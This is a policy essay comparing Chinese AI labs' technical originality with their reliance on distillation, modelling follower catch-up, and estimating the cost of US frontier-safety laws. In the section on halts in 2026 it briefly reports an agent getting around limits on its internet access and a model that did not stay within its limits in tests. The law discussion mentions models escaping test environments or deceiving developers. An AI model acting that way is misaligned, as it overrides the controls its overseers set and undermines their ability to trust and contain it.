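DeepSeek's most original work deals with the cost of running large models. A model generates each token using a process called attention, which draws on all the earlier tokens. It keeps some numbers for every earlier token in memory to avoid recalculating them for each new one. In a long conversation, storing these numbers takes enough memory to add significantly to the cost.

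DeepSeek's 2024 paper *DeepSeek-V2* introduced multi-head latent attention to shrink the data a model stores about earlier tokens. In a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed summary of 512 numbers and another 64 for the token's position, about a fifty-seventh as many in total, and the model reconstructs what it needs from them. Google researchers had earlier saved memory more simply by making several parts of the attention mechanism share the same stored numbers, but this tended to lower quality. DeepSeek reported that its method performed slightly better than ordinary attention. The problem was old, but nobody appears to have published this solution before, so the method counts as an invention.

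DeepSeek also changed the design of mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so it can hold a lot of knowledge without using all of it for every token. Google had built large language models this way in 2017. In *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), DeepSeek divided the experts into smaller ones. A model that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four and picking 8 of the resulting 64 gives about 4.4 billion combinations for the same amount of computation, so the experts can specialise much more finely.

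DeepSeek also set aside some experts for every token to use, an idea it credited partly to earlier work at Microsoft. It later found a gentler way to keep a few experts from being chosen too often, by slightly lowering an expert's chance of selection when it is overused and raising it when it is underused. V3, which combines these improvements to a known design, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 37 billion for each token.

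Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons a model makes between tokens. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes about five billion comparisons in each part of each layer for a text of 100,000 tokens. In the version that DeepSeek introduced in late 2025, a lightweight scoring system first picks the 2,048 earlier tokens that seem most relevant, and the main attention mechanism uses only those. This leaves about 205 million comparisons, though the overall saving is smaller because the scoring system still has to process every earlier token. OpenAI had published a form of sparse attention with fixed patterns of tokens in 2019, so DeepSeek's version is also an improvement on an existing idea.

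### Moonshot and the Muon optimiser

Moonshot's best-known contribution began with an American invention, an optimiser called Muon. An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Keller Jordan, an American researcher who later joined OpenAI, published Muon with several collaborators in late 2024. Unlike the usual optimiser, Adam, which treats each parameter separately, Muon treats a layer's parameters as a single table. If an adjustment would change the layer ten times as much in one direction as in another, Muon makes the two changes about equal, so the model also learns from weaker signals.

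Jordan's group had tested Muon on small models, and Moonshot scaled it up with some improvements. Its 2025 paper *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* reported that parameters grew too large in longer runs, and that layers of different shapes got adjustments of different sizes. Moonshot fixed the first problem by steadily shrinking the parameters and the second by rescaling the adjustments. It then matched Adam's results with about half the compute. For Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, it added a safeguard that scales parameters down when the numbers inside the attention mechanism become too large.

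### Which methods American developers adopted

Adoption by American developers is a better test of a Chinese method's originality than the company's own claims, because they would have little reason to adopt it if they already had something as good. The table includes one method from Alibaba, whose researchers added a gate to attention so that a model can ignore the result when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. Their paper on it won a best paper award at NeurIPS in 2025.

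| Method | Kind of work | American use |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Improvement | Microsoft and Nvidia have trained reasoning models with it |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | Improvement | Nvidia used its way of balancing the experts in Nemotron 3 Nano |
| Multi-head latent attention | Invention | OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama 4 use Google's simpler method instead |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | Improvement | None known |
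| Moonshot's changes to Muon | Scaling and improvement | PyTorch, the most popular software for training AI, offers its rescaling as an option |
| Alibaba's gated attention | Improvement | The startup Arcee AI used it in its Trinity models |

By this test, GRPO has had the most influence. Multi-head latent attention was the most original of the six, so its result is surprising. Developers elsewhere adopted it, including Moonshot and the French company Mistral. American companies have far more chips, so they may have thought the memory saving too small to justify a more complicated design.

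The test works only for published methods, so it can't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use any of these in their best models. In a January 2025 essay arguing for stricter export controls, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called DeepSeek's work on attention memory and mixtures of experts genuinely innovative. His praise is good evidence because he had no commercial reason to give it. He was less impressed by R1, which he thought had essentially replicated o1.

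### The six-million-dollar model

When R1 appeared, many people believed that DeepSeek had built it for about $6 million, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The $6 million figure came from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the model underneath R1. DeepSeek had used 2.788 million hours of chip time and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. CTV News reported that DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1, on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, at $294,000. The total of $5.87 million is close to the popular figure, but it covers only the final training runs and leaves out the other costs of developing R1.

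DeepSeek disclosed that the V3 figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the cost of buying chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million at $30,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that DeepSeek's total spending on servers was about $1.6 billion, though DeepSeek hasn't confirmed this. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars. On the same basis, V3 was therefore several times cheaper to train than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than a hundred times cheaper.

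In their September 2026 advisory, the US agencies also objected that the figure excludes the cost of distilled data. Including the purchase price would hardly change the figure. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for Anthropic's mid-sized models, even the higher estimate of DeepSeek's tokens from Claude comes to less than $60,000. The agencies have a better point if they mean that American companies had spent far more to make that data possible, though every follower's costs look low in that sense.

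### Liang on following and contributing

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, Liang complained that Chinese companies follow others too much. He said the real gap between Chinese and American AI is between imitation and originality, not the one or two years people often cite. He argued that China had benefited for decades from technology created elsewhere and should gradually become a contributor as its economy grew. He said multi-head latent attention began with one young researcher's personal interest, and that the company then gave the researcher a team. He also admitted that Chinese developers might need about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their training methods and use of data were less efficient.

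His emphasis seems to have changed since. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* cites a transcript of a 2026 meeting with investors in which he says the main gap with the United States is access to resources, not technical know-how. He also rejects the idea that DeepSeek prefers small budgets. 台灣產經新聞網's *DeepSeek押注AGI路線 創辦人梁文峰：克制本身就是戰略* (2026) reports him as saying that larger models are better and that a compute shortage forced the company to be efficient.

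EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not officially confirmed the transcript, and a founder seeking money has a reason to tell investors he lacks it. But his explanation fits the methods, most of which save memory or compute. DeepSeek's engineers still had to invent these methods, though chip shortages probably influenced which ones they developed.

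### The models of 2026

DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, combines ideas from several sources. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, the larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion for each token and can handle a million tokens at once. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains that some layers merge every four tokens' stored entries into one and then use sparse attention, while others compress the entries much more heavily and apply attention to all the compressed entries. At a million tokens, V4 needs about a tenth of the attention memory that DeepSeek's previous model would need.

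V4 also modifies residual connections, which Microsoft's former team in Beijing introduced. In 2024, DeepSeek's competitor ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, proposed that information travel between layers in several parallel streams that mix along the way. In a very deep network, this can amplify the signal too much. If each of 60 layers makes it 5% stronger, it ends up almost 19 times as strong. DeepSeek requires the mixing table to consist of non-negative numbers in which every row and column adds up to 1, as *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) describes. Mixing can then redistribute the signal among the streams but can't amplify it. DeepSeek trained the model with Muon, an algorithm developed by an American. V4 as a whole is therefore neither simply copied nor simply original.

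Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, is a similar mixture of borrowed and original work. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. In most layers, it replaces ordinary attention with a fixed-size memory that it updates as it reads, so a text ten times as long takes about ten times the work instead of a hundred. This improves on a method from researchers at MIT and Nvidia. Each layer in K3 can also draw selectively on earlier layers, whereas an ordinary residual connection adds them all together.

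Moonshot's Huang Zhenxin told reporters that K3's progress came from original architecture, not distillation (李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). He exaggerated at least the novelty of Moonshot's optimiser, which he presented as completely new although it is a version of Muon.

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable model to help develop K3 and that the company had obtained restricted Nvidia chips (Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data contained text from Claude, but the text could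 have come from an older Claude model or from the public internet.

The timing makes Fable an unlikely main source. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, told TechCrunch that Fable had been publicly available only since July 1, which left about two weeks to generate the data, train a model and release it. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 for other reasons, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance. Moonshot may still have gained a lot from the 3.4 million earlier exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. K3 probably drew on both original engineering and Claude's answers, but outsiders can't determine the proportions.

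Xiaomi, better known for phones and cars, has reached version 2.6 of its MiMo models. According to Xiaomi's report on an earlier version, MiMo-V2-Flash, five out of six layers process only nearby text, a pattern that Google had used in Gemma 3. The model also predicts several tokens at once, as Meta's researchers had proposed in 2024, and learns from several specialised models that Xiaomi trained itself. The work skilfully improves on existing methods but introduces little that is new in principle. Xiaomi was not among the six companies in the US advisory.

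On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI traced the campaign back to July, so it can't explain much about K3, though it could matter more for later models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an October update of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's flagship model. That report rests on anonymous sources, and nobody has published technical evidence for it.

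### How much the follower depends on the leader

Chinese companies produce new methods, and American developers have adopted some of them. But no Chinese company has yet started a line of research as important as the transformer, the large language model or the reasoning model. Nearly all the methods above make an existing kind of model cheaper, more stable or better with long texts. One reason may be that new lines of research require large, uncertain experiments, which companies with few chips avoid when they can wait for an American company to try them first.

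Chinese laboratories' dependence on the outputs of American models is harder to measure. CNAS points out that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't settle the question. Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding and science, which may be the easiest skills to distil, but a company short of compute would also choose to work on those skills.

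American companies may soon provide a better test by making distillation harder. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK. If Chinese companies can't get similar data elsewhere and their lag grows well beyond seven months, they probably depended on it heavily. If the lag stays about the same, their own research matters more than US officials believe. Chip shortages would also make the lag grow, so they could confuse the result.

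For now, the evidence suggests that distillation saves Chinese companies time and money but isn't the source of most of their ability. A company that could only copy answers would not have designed V4's attention or got Muon to work on a trillion-parameter model. DeepSeek and Moonshot could probably build strong models without access to American ones, but more slowly, and they would have to learn for themselves which expensive ideas work.

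## Whether a follower overtakes when the leader slows down

If American developers slow down, Chinese developers get more time to catch up but also have less new American work to copy. People who argue from rivalry usually mention only the extra time, while some of their critics mention only the copying and conclude that slowing the United States would slow China too.

An essay in The Conversation from September 2026 makes the critics' case with an analogy from Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment. Chinese companies have perhaps a tenth of America's compute, so they rely on distillation, and American progress pulls them along as a speedboat pulls a water skier. If the boat slows down, the skier must too. Arbel and Tokson agree that racing ahead often speeds up competitors instead of leaving them behind. Toner, Xiao and Ding's *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*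 (2023) had already compared Chinese developers to a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream.

These two analogies lead to different conclusions. A water skier has no engine and sinks when the boat stops. But a cyclist in the leader's slipstream saves energy and may well ride past when the leader tires. So the critics are right only if Chinese companies would make little progress on their own.

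### How knowledge reaches a follower

A follower can learn from a leader in at least six ways:

- Publication. OpenAI was a small laboratory when it used Google's published transformer design to overtake Google.
- Open weights. DeepSeek built some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama. Arbel and Tokson add that Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out DeepSeek's methods, so knowledge also flows from China to America.
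- Movement of staff. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explains that a valuable secret about training may be only a sentence long. Researchers carry such secrets in their heads when they change jobs.
- Proof that something works. The release of o1 told competitors which idea to pursue.
- Copying from outputs, or distillation. Toner points out that this can speed up parts of a model's development but can't reproduce the whole model. She thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up.
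- Theft. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its technology. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage for taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips.

If American developers stopped making progress, all of these would eventually run out. That might take a while, though, because American companies have unpublished methods and unreleased models that departing employees or thieves could still pass on.

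OpenAI's history fits the water-skier analogy poorly. OpenAI borrowed its most important idea from Google, added research of its own, and overtook Google while Google was still advancing.

### A simple model

The simple model below helps separate the effects of copying from those of independent research. Its numbers are made up for illustration and are not a forecast.

Suppose the leader gains *g* points a year on a capability index. The follower gains *h* points a year from its own research, plus *c* times the gap, because a follower further behind has more to copy. Let *g* be 15, roughly the recent pace of the frontier on Epoch AI's index, and let *c* be 2. A follower 6 points behind then gains 12 points a year by copying.

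The gap settles down when the follower gains as much each year as the leader does:

*h* + *c* × gap = *g*, so the steady gap is (*g* − *h*)/*c*.

The leader needs gap/*g* years to cover that distance, so the follower's lag in years is

(1 − *h*/*g*)/*c*.

Here are the results for a pure copier (*h* = 0) and for a follower that also does some research of its own (*h* = 6):

| Leader's pace | Pure copier | Follower with *h* = 6 |
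|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 7.5 points, or 6 months, behind | 4.5 points, or 3.6 months, behind |
| 12 points a year | 6 points, or 6 months, behind | 3 points, or 3 months, behind |

When the leader slows from 15 to 12, both followers eventually slow to 12 too. So slowing the United States would slow China even if China did a good deal of its own research. The pure copier stays six months behind, while the other follower gets a little closer.

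Neither follower overtakes the leader. A follower can overtake only if the leader's pace falls below what the follower can manage alone. With *h* = 6, the leader would have to slow by more than 60%.

If the leader stops completely, the pure copier keeps getting closer but never passes. The follower with *h* = 6 draws level after about 5.5 months, then pulls ahead at only 6 points a year because it has nothing left to copy. The general formula for the time to draw level is ln(*g*/*h*)/*c* years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

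President Trump faced a version of the question of what happens if the leader stops and later starts again in May 2026. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) recounts that he called off the signing of an order on voluntary government tests 90 days before a model's release, saying that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. In June, he signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days.

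Suppose, very pessimistically, that the longer test had stopped all American progress for three months. The follower with *h* = 6 would have narrowed the gap from 4.5 points to 1.5, but would not have overtaken the leader. Once the leader returned to its old pace, it would regain half the lost ground in about four months and most of it within a year. Testing every later model for three months wouldn't shrink the gap further, as long as developers kept working during the tests, because new models would arrive later but just as often.

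After a one-year stop, the follower would be about three points ahead. The leader would need about four more months to retake first place, or less if it copied the follower. The follower would have led for about 11 months in total. That would be tolerable in ordinary economic competition, but it could be disastrous if a lead became decisive during those months.

### The same lag with different followers

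Chinese models are about seven months behind, but we can't tell from the lag alone how independent their developers are. A follower that does no research but copies quickly can be just as far behind as one that does a lot of research but copies slowly. Every follower in the next table is seven months behind a leader that gains 15 points a year.

| Follower's own research, *h* | Copying rate, *c* | Time to draw level if the leader stops |
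|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | Never |
| 3 | 1.4 | 14 months |
| 6 | 1.0 | 11 months |
| 10 | 0.6 | 8.5 months |
| 15 | 0 | 7 months |

People who say a seven-month pause would erase a seven-month lead assume that China copies nothing and that its own research is as fast as America's. The more Chinese companies depend on American work, the longer American developers could pause before anyone passed them.

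The evidence on Chinese originality suggests that *h* is well above zero but well below the American pace. Sheehan thinks that greater access to capital and compute has helped American companies regain some of their advantage in the past year. Nobody has good enough evidence to say whether *h* is 3 or 10.

*h* also includes progress that isn't original. A company that trains a bigger model with known methods on its own country's chips makes progress without new American work. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, Graylin describes a Chinese food delivery company that trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 50,000 Huawei chips. He puts it a few months behind American models, though he cites no test scores. If he is right, *h* could rise with Huawei's production, even if Chinese researchers had no more new ideas.

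Researchers could learn more about *h* by watching the Chinese lag when the American pace changes. If the frontier slows and the lag stays at seven months, copying probably explains most Chinese progress. If the lag shrinks, Chinese research probably matters more. The test would work only if China's access to chips and American outputs stayed about the same.

### What economists have learned about catching up

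The model simplifies one that the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed in 1966 to explain how countries adopt technology from abroad. They thought that better-educated countries adopt it faster. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, show that in this model every follower eventually grows at the leader's pace, with the leader acting as a "locomotive".

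That doesn't mean the gap closes. Nelson (1967) observed in *The Technology Gap* that the gap between the United States and Europe had existed since the nineteenth century. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) get a similar result in *Technology and Economic Development* from a model of individual companies' decisions. A country that falls further behind speeds up because it has more technology to adopt, then slows down again as it approaches the frontier and has less left to adopt.

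Some followers fall further behind. Benhabib and Spiegel also tested a version in which countries copy poorly when they are very far behind, using data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They estimated that 27 of these countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep up with the United States, and 22 of the 27 did fall further behind. According to Sheehan, China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, so its AI industry isn't short of education. But there could be a similar threshold for compute, because a laboratory can understand a new method and still have too few chips to use it.

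The most important lesson for a pause is that countries, like the companies in König and colleagues' model, choose how much to copy. In a simple case that Benhabib and Spiegel sketch, a country moves all its researchers from imitation to innovation once the gap is small enough. Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti (2012), in *Catch-Up and Fall-Back Through Innovation and Imitation*, ask whether some rich countries might choose to fall back and free-ride on the innovators. A country might therefore have a low *h* because it sensibly chooses to copy while copying is easy, in which case *h* would be a poor measure of what its researchers could do if they had to.

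An American pause would change that decision. Suppose that on the day the leader stops, the pure copier in the first table starts to gain 6 points a year from its own research. It then catches up in about 7.5 months instead of never. This is a serious problem for the claim that a copier can't overtake, and *The Conversation*'s essay doesn't address it.

The switch from imitation to innovation might be slow, however. *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2002) argues that innovation needs younger companies, shorter business relationships and more careful selection of managers than imitation does. Countries that can't make the switch never reach the frontier, and companies that profit from the old policies may bribe politicians to keep them. China has already made part of the switch, as its more productive manufacturers were the most likely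 to do R&D. DeepSeek and Moonshot also have research teams that could start work on new ideas right away, though they are short of chips for large experiments.

### If copying becomes harder

The model treats *c* as a constant, but governments and companies can change it. If *c* falls from 2 to 1, the follower with *h* = 6 lags by 7.2 months instead of 3.6, and needs 11 months instead of 5.5 to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Stopping theft and distillation would therefore give American developers more time for safety tests.

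Companies could also use secrecy as an excuse to avoid oversight. Toner warns against this and says that most of what governments and the public need to know overlaps very little with trade secrets. For instance, officials can read a model's test results without learning how to build it. Disclosing how far a company has automated its own research, one item on her list, seems riskier. Competitors could infer from a high figure that an approach works, much as they did from o1's release. The company could avoid most of that risk by giving the figure to officials or an auditor in confidence.

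Export controls probably lower both *c* and *h*, because a laboratory needs chips for copying as well as for research. But they have held China back less than *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter post from 2023, predicted. It said the controls "all but guarantee" that China wouldn't get the chips it needed to train the next generation of AI systems, but Chinese companies have since trained models that are only months behind.

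A single discovery can change both how fast a follower copies and how well it invents. Arbel and Tokson argue that before o1, much of the American lead came from having more chips, data and money. The release of o1 then showed that a better training method could also produce large gains, and Chinese laboratories could compete much better on methods than on chips. If they are right, this one American release helped China copy faster and invent better.

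The model would not apply at all if AI did most AI research. The leader's pace would then depend on how good its AI already was, so a short pause could set the leader back by much more than the length of the pause.

### If applications matter more than models

China might get ahead without its models ever passing American ones. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chipmaking. Until then, it accepts that its models will be a year or two behind and tries to put them into robots, drones and missile targeting systems before the United States does the same with better ones.

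History gives some support to the idea that how intensively a country uses a technology matters more than when the technology arrives. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) finds that over the past 200 years, the lag between rich and poorer countries in getting new technologies has shrunk, but the gap in how intensively they use them has widened.

It isn't clear that China would win on these terms. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2023) told senators that China looks much weaker when judged by how well it spreads new technology through its economy than by what it invents. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he points to the limited adoption of earlier digital technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled workers. Beijing is now trying to close that gap and, according to Graylin, wants 70% of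 industry to use AI within four or five years.

If applications decide the competition, a pause in training frontier models matters less than in the model above, because American companies and agencies could keep finding uses for the models they already have. The American military adopts new models so slowly that a three-month pause would hardly affect it.

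## What safety oversight costs a developer in money and time

Oversight can cost a developer money that it might have spent on training, and it can delay a model's release. A rich company can raise more money, but it can't recover lost time. How much money and time oversight takes depends on what the rules require, and three states have now written detailed rules.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act all cover developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 400 trillion useful calculations a second in training, so a training run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours. It would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its chips. DeepSeek's V3 took about 4% of that chip time, so none of these laws would have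 covered it.

| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Safety frameworks and audits a year after enactment |
| Large developer | Revenue over $500 million a year | Same | Same | Over three years, revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI |
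| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly | Yearly, plus ongoing assessment of the very largest |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per day |

The Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects its models from theft. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each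 model and reporting incidents.

New York's legislature first passed a harsher version of the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment, as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), also makes large developers share the cost of the office that supervises them.

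California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York and Illinois give it 72 hours. All three shorten this to 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Under these state laws, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model's escape from a test environment might not qualify if nobody was hurt, unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that greatly increased the danger. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the injury condition, so developers would have to report more incidents.

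Illinois's main addition is the audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, lets auditors read unredacted documents, but the company may require them to do so on its premises and forbid them to take copies. The auditors check whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, but they don't certify that its models are safe.

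The FRONTIER Act would go further for a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a licensed outside organisation would have to judge whether the company keeps risks low enough for a model's benefits to outweigh them. This could become expensive, because the organisation would have a good reason to demand a lot of fixes. The government would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes.

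These laws apply to foreign companies as well as American ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. A Chinese company that offered a large enough model there would have the same duties, though it would be harder for New York to collect a fine from a company based in China.

### An estimate of 1% or 2%

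Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of rules like California's. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. A company pays higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for the same work. He then guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Even at the lower figure, the tests would add 0.1% to the cost.

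People who worked at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total ten times as high, or 1% of training costs. He added perhaps another 1% for later rules, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. Illinois has since passed a law requiring outside audits. If training costs 2% more, a company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best can train one about 9.8 times as large (10/1.02).

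The estimate depends heavily on how much GPT-6 costs to train. If training costs $1 billion instead, the $25 million for tests is 2.5% of that, and multiplying by ten to cover everything else gives 25%. The multiplier of ten is only the opinion of a few unnamed employees.

The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act better show how the burden varies with size. Three years of tests at $25 million a year cost $75 million. That is 0.75% of the spending of a company that has just reached the $10 billion threshold, but 7.5% for one that has just reached the $1 billion threshold. The bill doesn't require the smaller company to buy the same tests or undergo the ongoing assessment. But the company would still need a framework and a yearly audit, and such costs take up a larger share of a newcomer's budget than of OpenAI's. This gives some support to David Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture, although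 a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is not a small business.

Alexander counts the tests as a cost of the law, as if no developer would run them otherwise. According to both the Californian and New York texts, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. Both states also accept a company's existing report on a model if it contains the required information. For a company that already does this work, the main added costs are lawyers, filings, fees and, in Illinois, an auditor.

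Alexander's figure and these adjustments are guesses, and outsiders have little to check them against because the state laws don't make developers disclose their compliance costs. His 1% estimate is plausible for the largest companies but probably too low for the smallest ones that count as large.

### Turning money into days

A developer that can afford slightly less computing power this year can make up the difference by waiting a little, because the compute used in frontier training grows so fast. If it grows fivefold a year, close to what Epoch AI has estimated, the wait in days is

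365 × ln(1 + extra cost) / ln(5).

Growth may slow as chips and electricity run short, so the table also shows what happens if compute only doubles each year.

| Extra cost of training | Wait if compute grows fivefold a year | Wait if compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 5 days |
| 2% | 4.5 days | 10 days |
| 10% | 22 days | 50 days |
| 100% | 157 days | 365 days |

Chinese models are about seven months behind, so a 2% cost would use up about one-fiftieth of the lead. Even a 10% cost would use up about a tenth of it at the faster growth rate and about a quarter at the slower one.

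Alexander raises a better objection to his own estimate, which is that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and there might be ten such burdens. If each added 10% to the original cost, training would cost twice as much and the delay would be about five months, which is most of the lead. Someone who accepts that each rule is cheap can still reasonably worry about their combined cost. The costs of the three state laws don't add up this way, because the laws mostly require the same work.

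The conversion probably overstates the wait, because it assumes that every dollar spent on compliance comes out of the training budget. A company with rising revenue could pay for both. American developers are also short of chips, but hiring an auditor doesn't use any, so only tests that run on the same chips as training compete directly with training.

### Delay and the halts of 2026

None of the three state laws makes a company wait for permission to release a model. A developer must publish its report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" the release. The Illinois audit is annual and isn't a condition of release. A shortage of auditors could still cause problems. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, one version of SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement, and Illinois has given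 companies until 2028.

The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses a present or impending catastrophic risk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* calls this power unique. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. One of each would last up to about four and a half months, well over half the American lead. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, but a mistaken order could still set a company back far longer than all the paperwork in the four laws.

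Nobody has yet used such a power on a frontier model, so the closest evidence comes from companies that chose to stop work after the security incidents of summer 2026. Axios reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* says the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

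OpenAI stopped again in late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. This time it paused training, evaluation and other uses of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced an end to the pause by early October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

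These halts show that a leading developer can stop important work for weeks without dropping out of the competition. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than a week after it lifted the August hold. Two weeks is about 7% of a seven-month lead, and the actual loss was probably smaller because other work continued. The later events are harder to interpret. A shelved release can lose a developer customers and revenue without slowing research, while an open-ended pause in training could slow it a great deal.

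OpenAI's August pause can't show how long a government would make a company wait, because OpenAI chose what to stop and when to restart, and it knew its own systems. An official with less information, who would be blamed more for an accident than for a delay, might take longer to lift an order. Officials might also have let some of the work that OpenAI stopped continue. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when GPT-6 Astra would have come out without the pause.

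The halts also show that poor safety causes delays. Suppose oversight delays a developer by 4.5 days a year, as in Alexander's 2% case, and an accident stops work for two weeks. Oversight would save as much time as it takes if it lowered the yearly chance of such an accident by about 32 percentage points. For a three-month shutdown, five points would be enough. Alexander makes a similar argument about governments, which he expects to overreact after a disaster. But audits save time only if they prevent accidents, and there is no evidence yet on how often they would.

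### Whether safety training makes models less capable

Developers might also respond to oversight by training their models more heavily to refuse dangerous requests, which could make the models worse at other things. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. None of the four laws requires any particular training, but all of them press large developers to reduce the risks they find.

Crude safety training can greatly weaken a model's reasoning. In *Safety Tax*, a 2025 paper, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues trained an open reasoning model on short, flat refusals. The model became much safer, but its reasoning scores fell sharply. Training it on examples that included reasoning about each request lowered its scores less, but left it more willing to help with harmful requests than the refusal training did.

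Better examples seem to remove most of the loss. Another 2025 paper, *STAR-1*, trained reasoning models on 1,000 carefully chosen examples of thinking about a safety policy before answering. Safety scores rose by an average of 40%, and scores on reasoning tests fell by an average of 1.1%. Both studies used open models much smaller than frontier models, so the figures may not carry over exactly.

Developers can also have a second system check a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that such a filter, built mainly to stop people getting help with weapons, added 23.7% to the compute needed to run its model. A year later it reported a new version that added about 1% and wrongly refused about one harmless request in 2,000. The extra compute makes each answer more expensive but doesn't slow the training of the next model. A filter can still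 make a model less useful to legitimate experts, such as biologists whose questions look dangerous.

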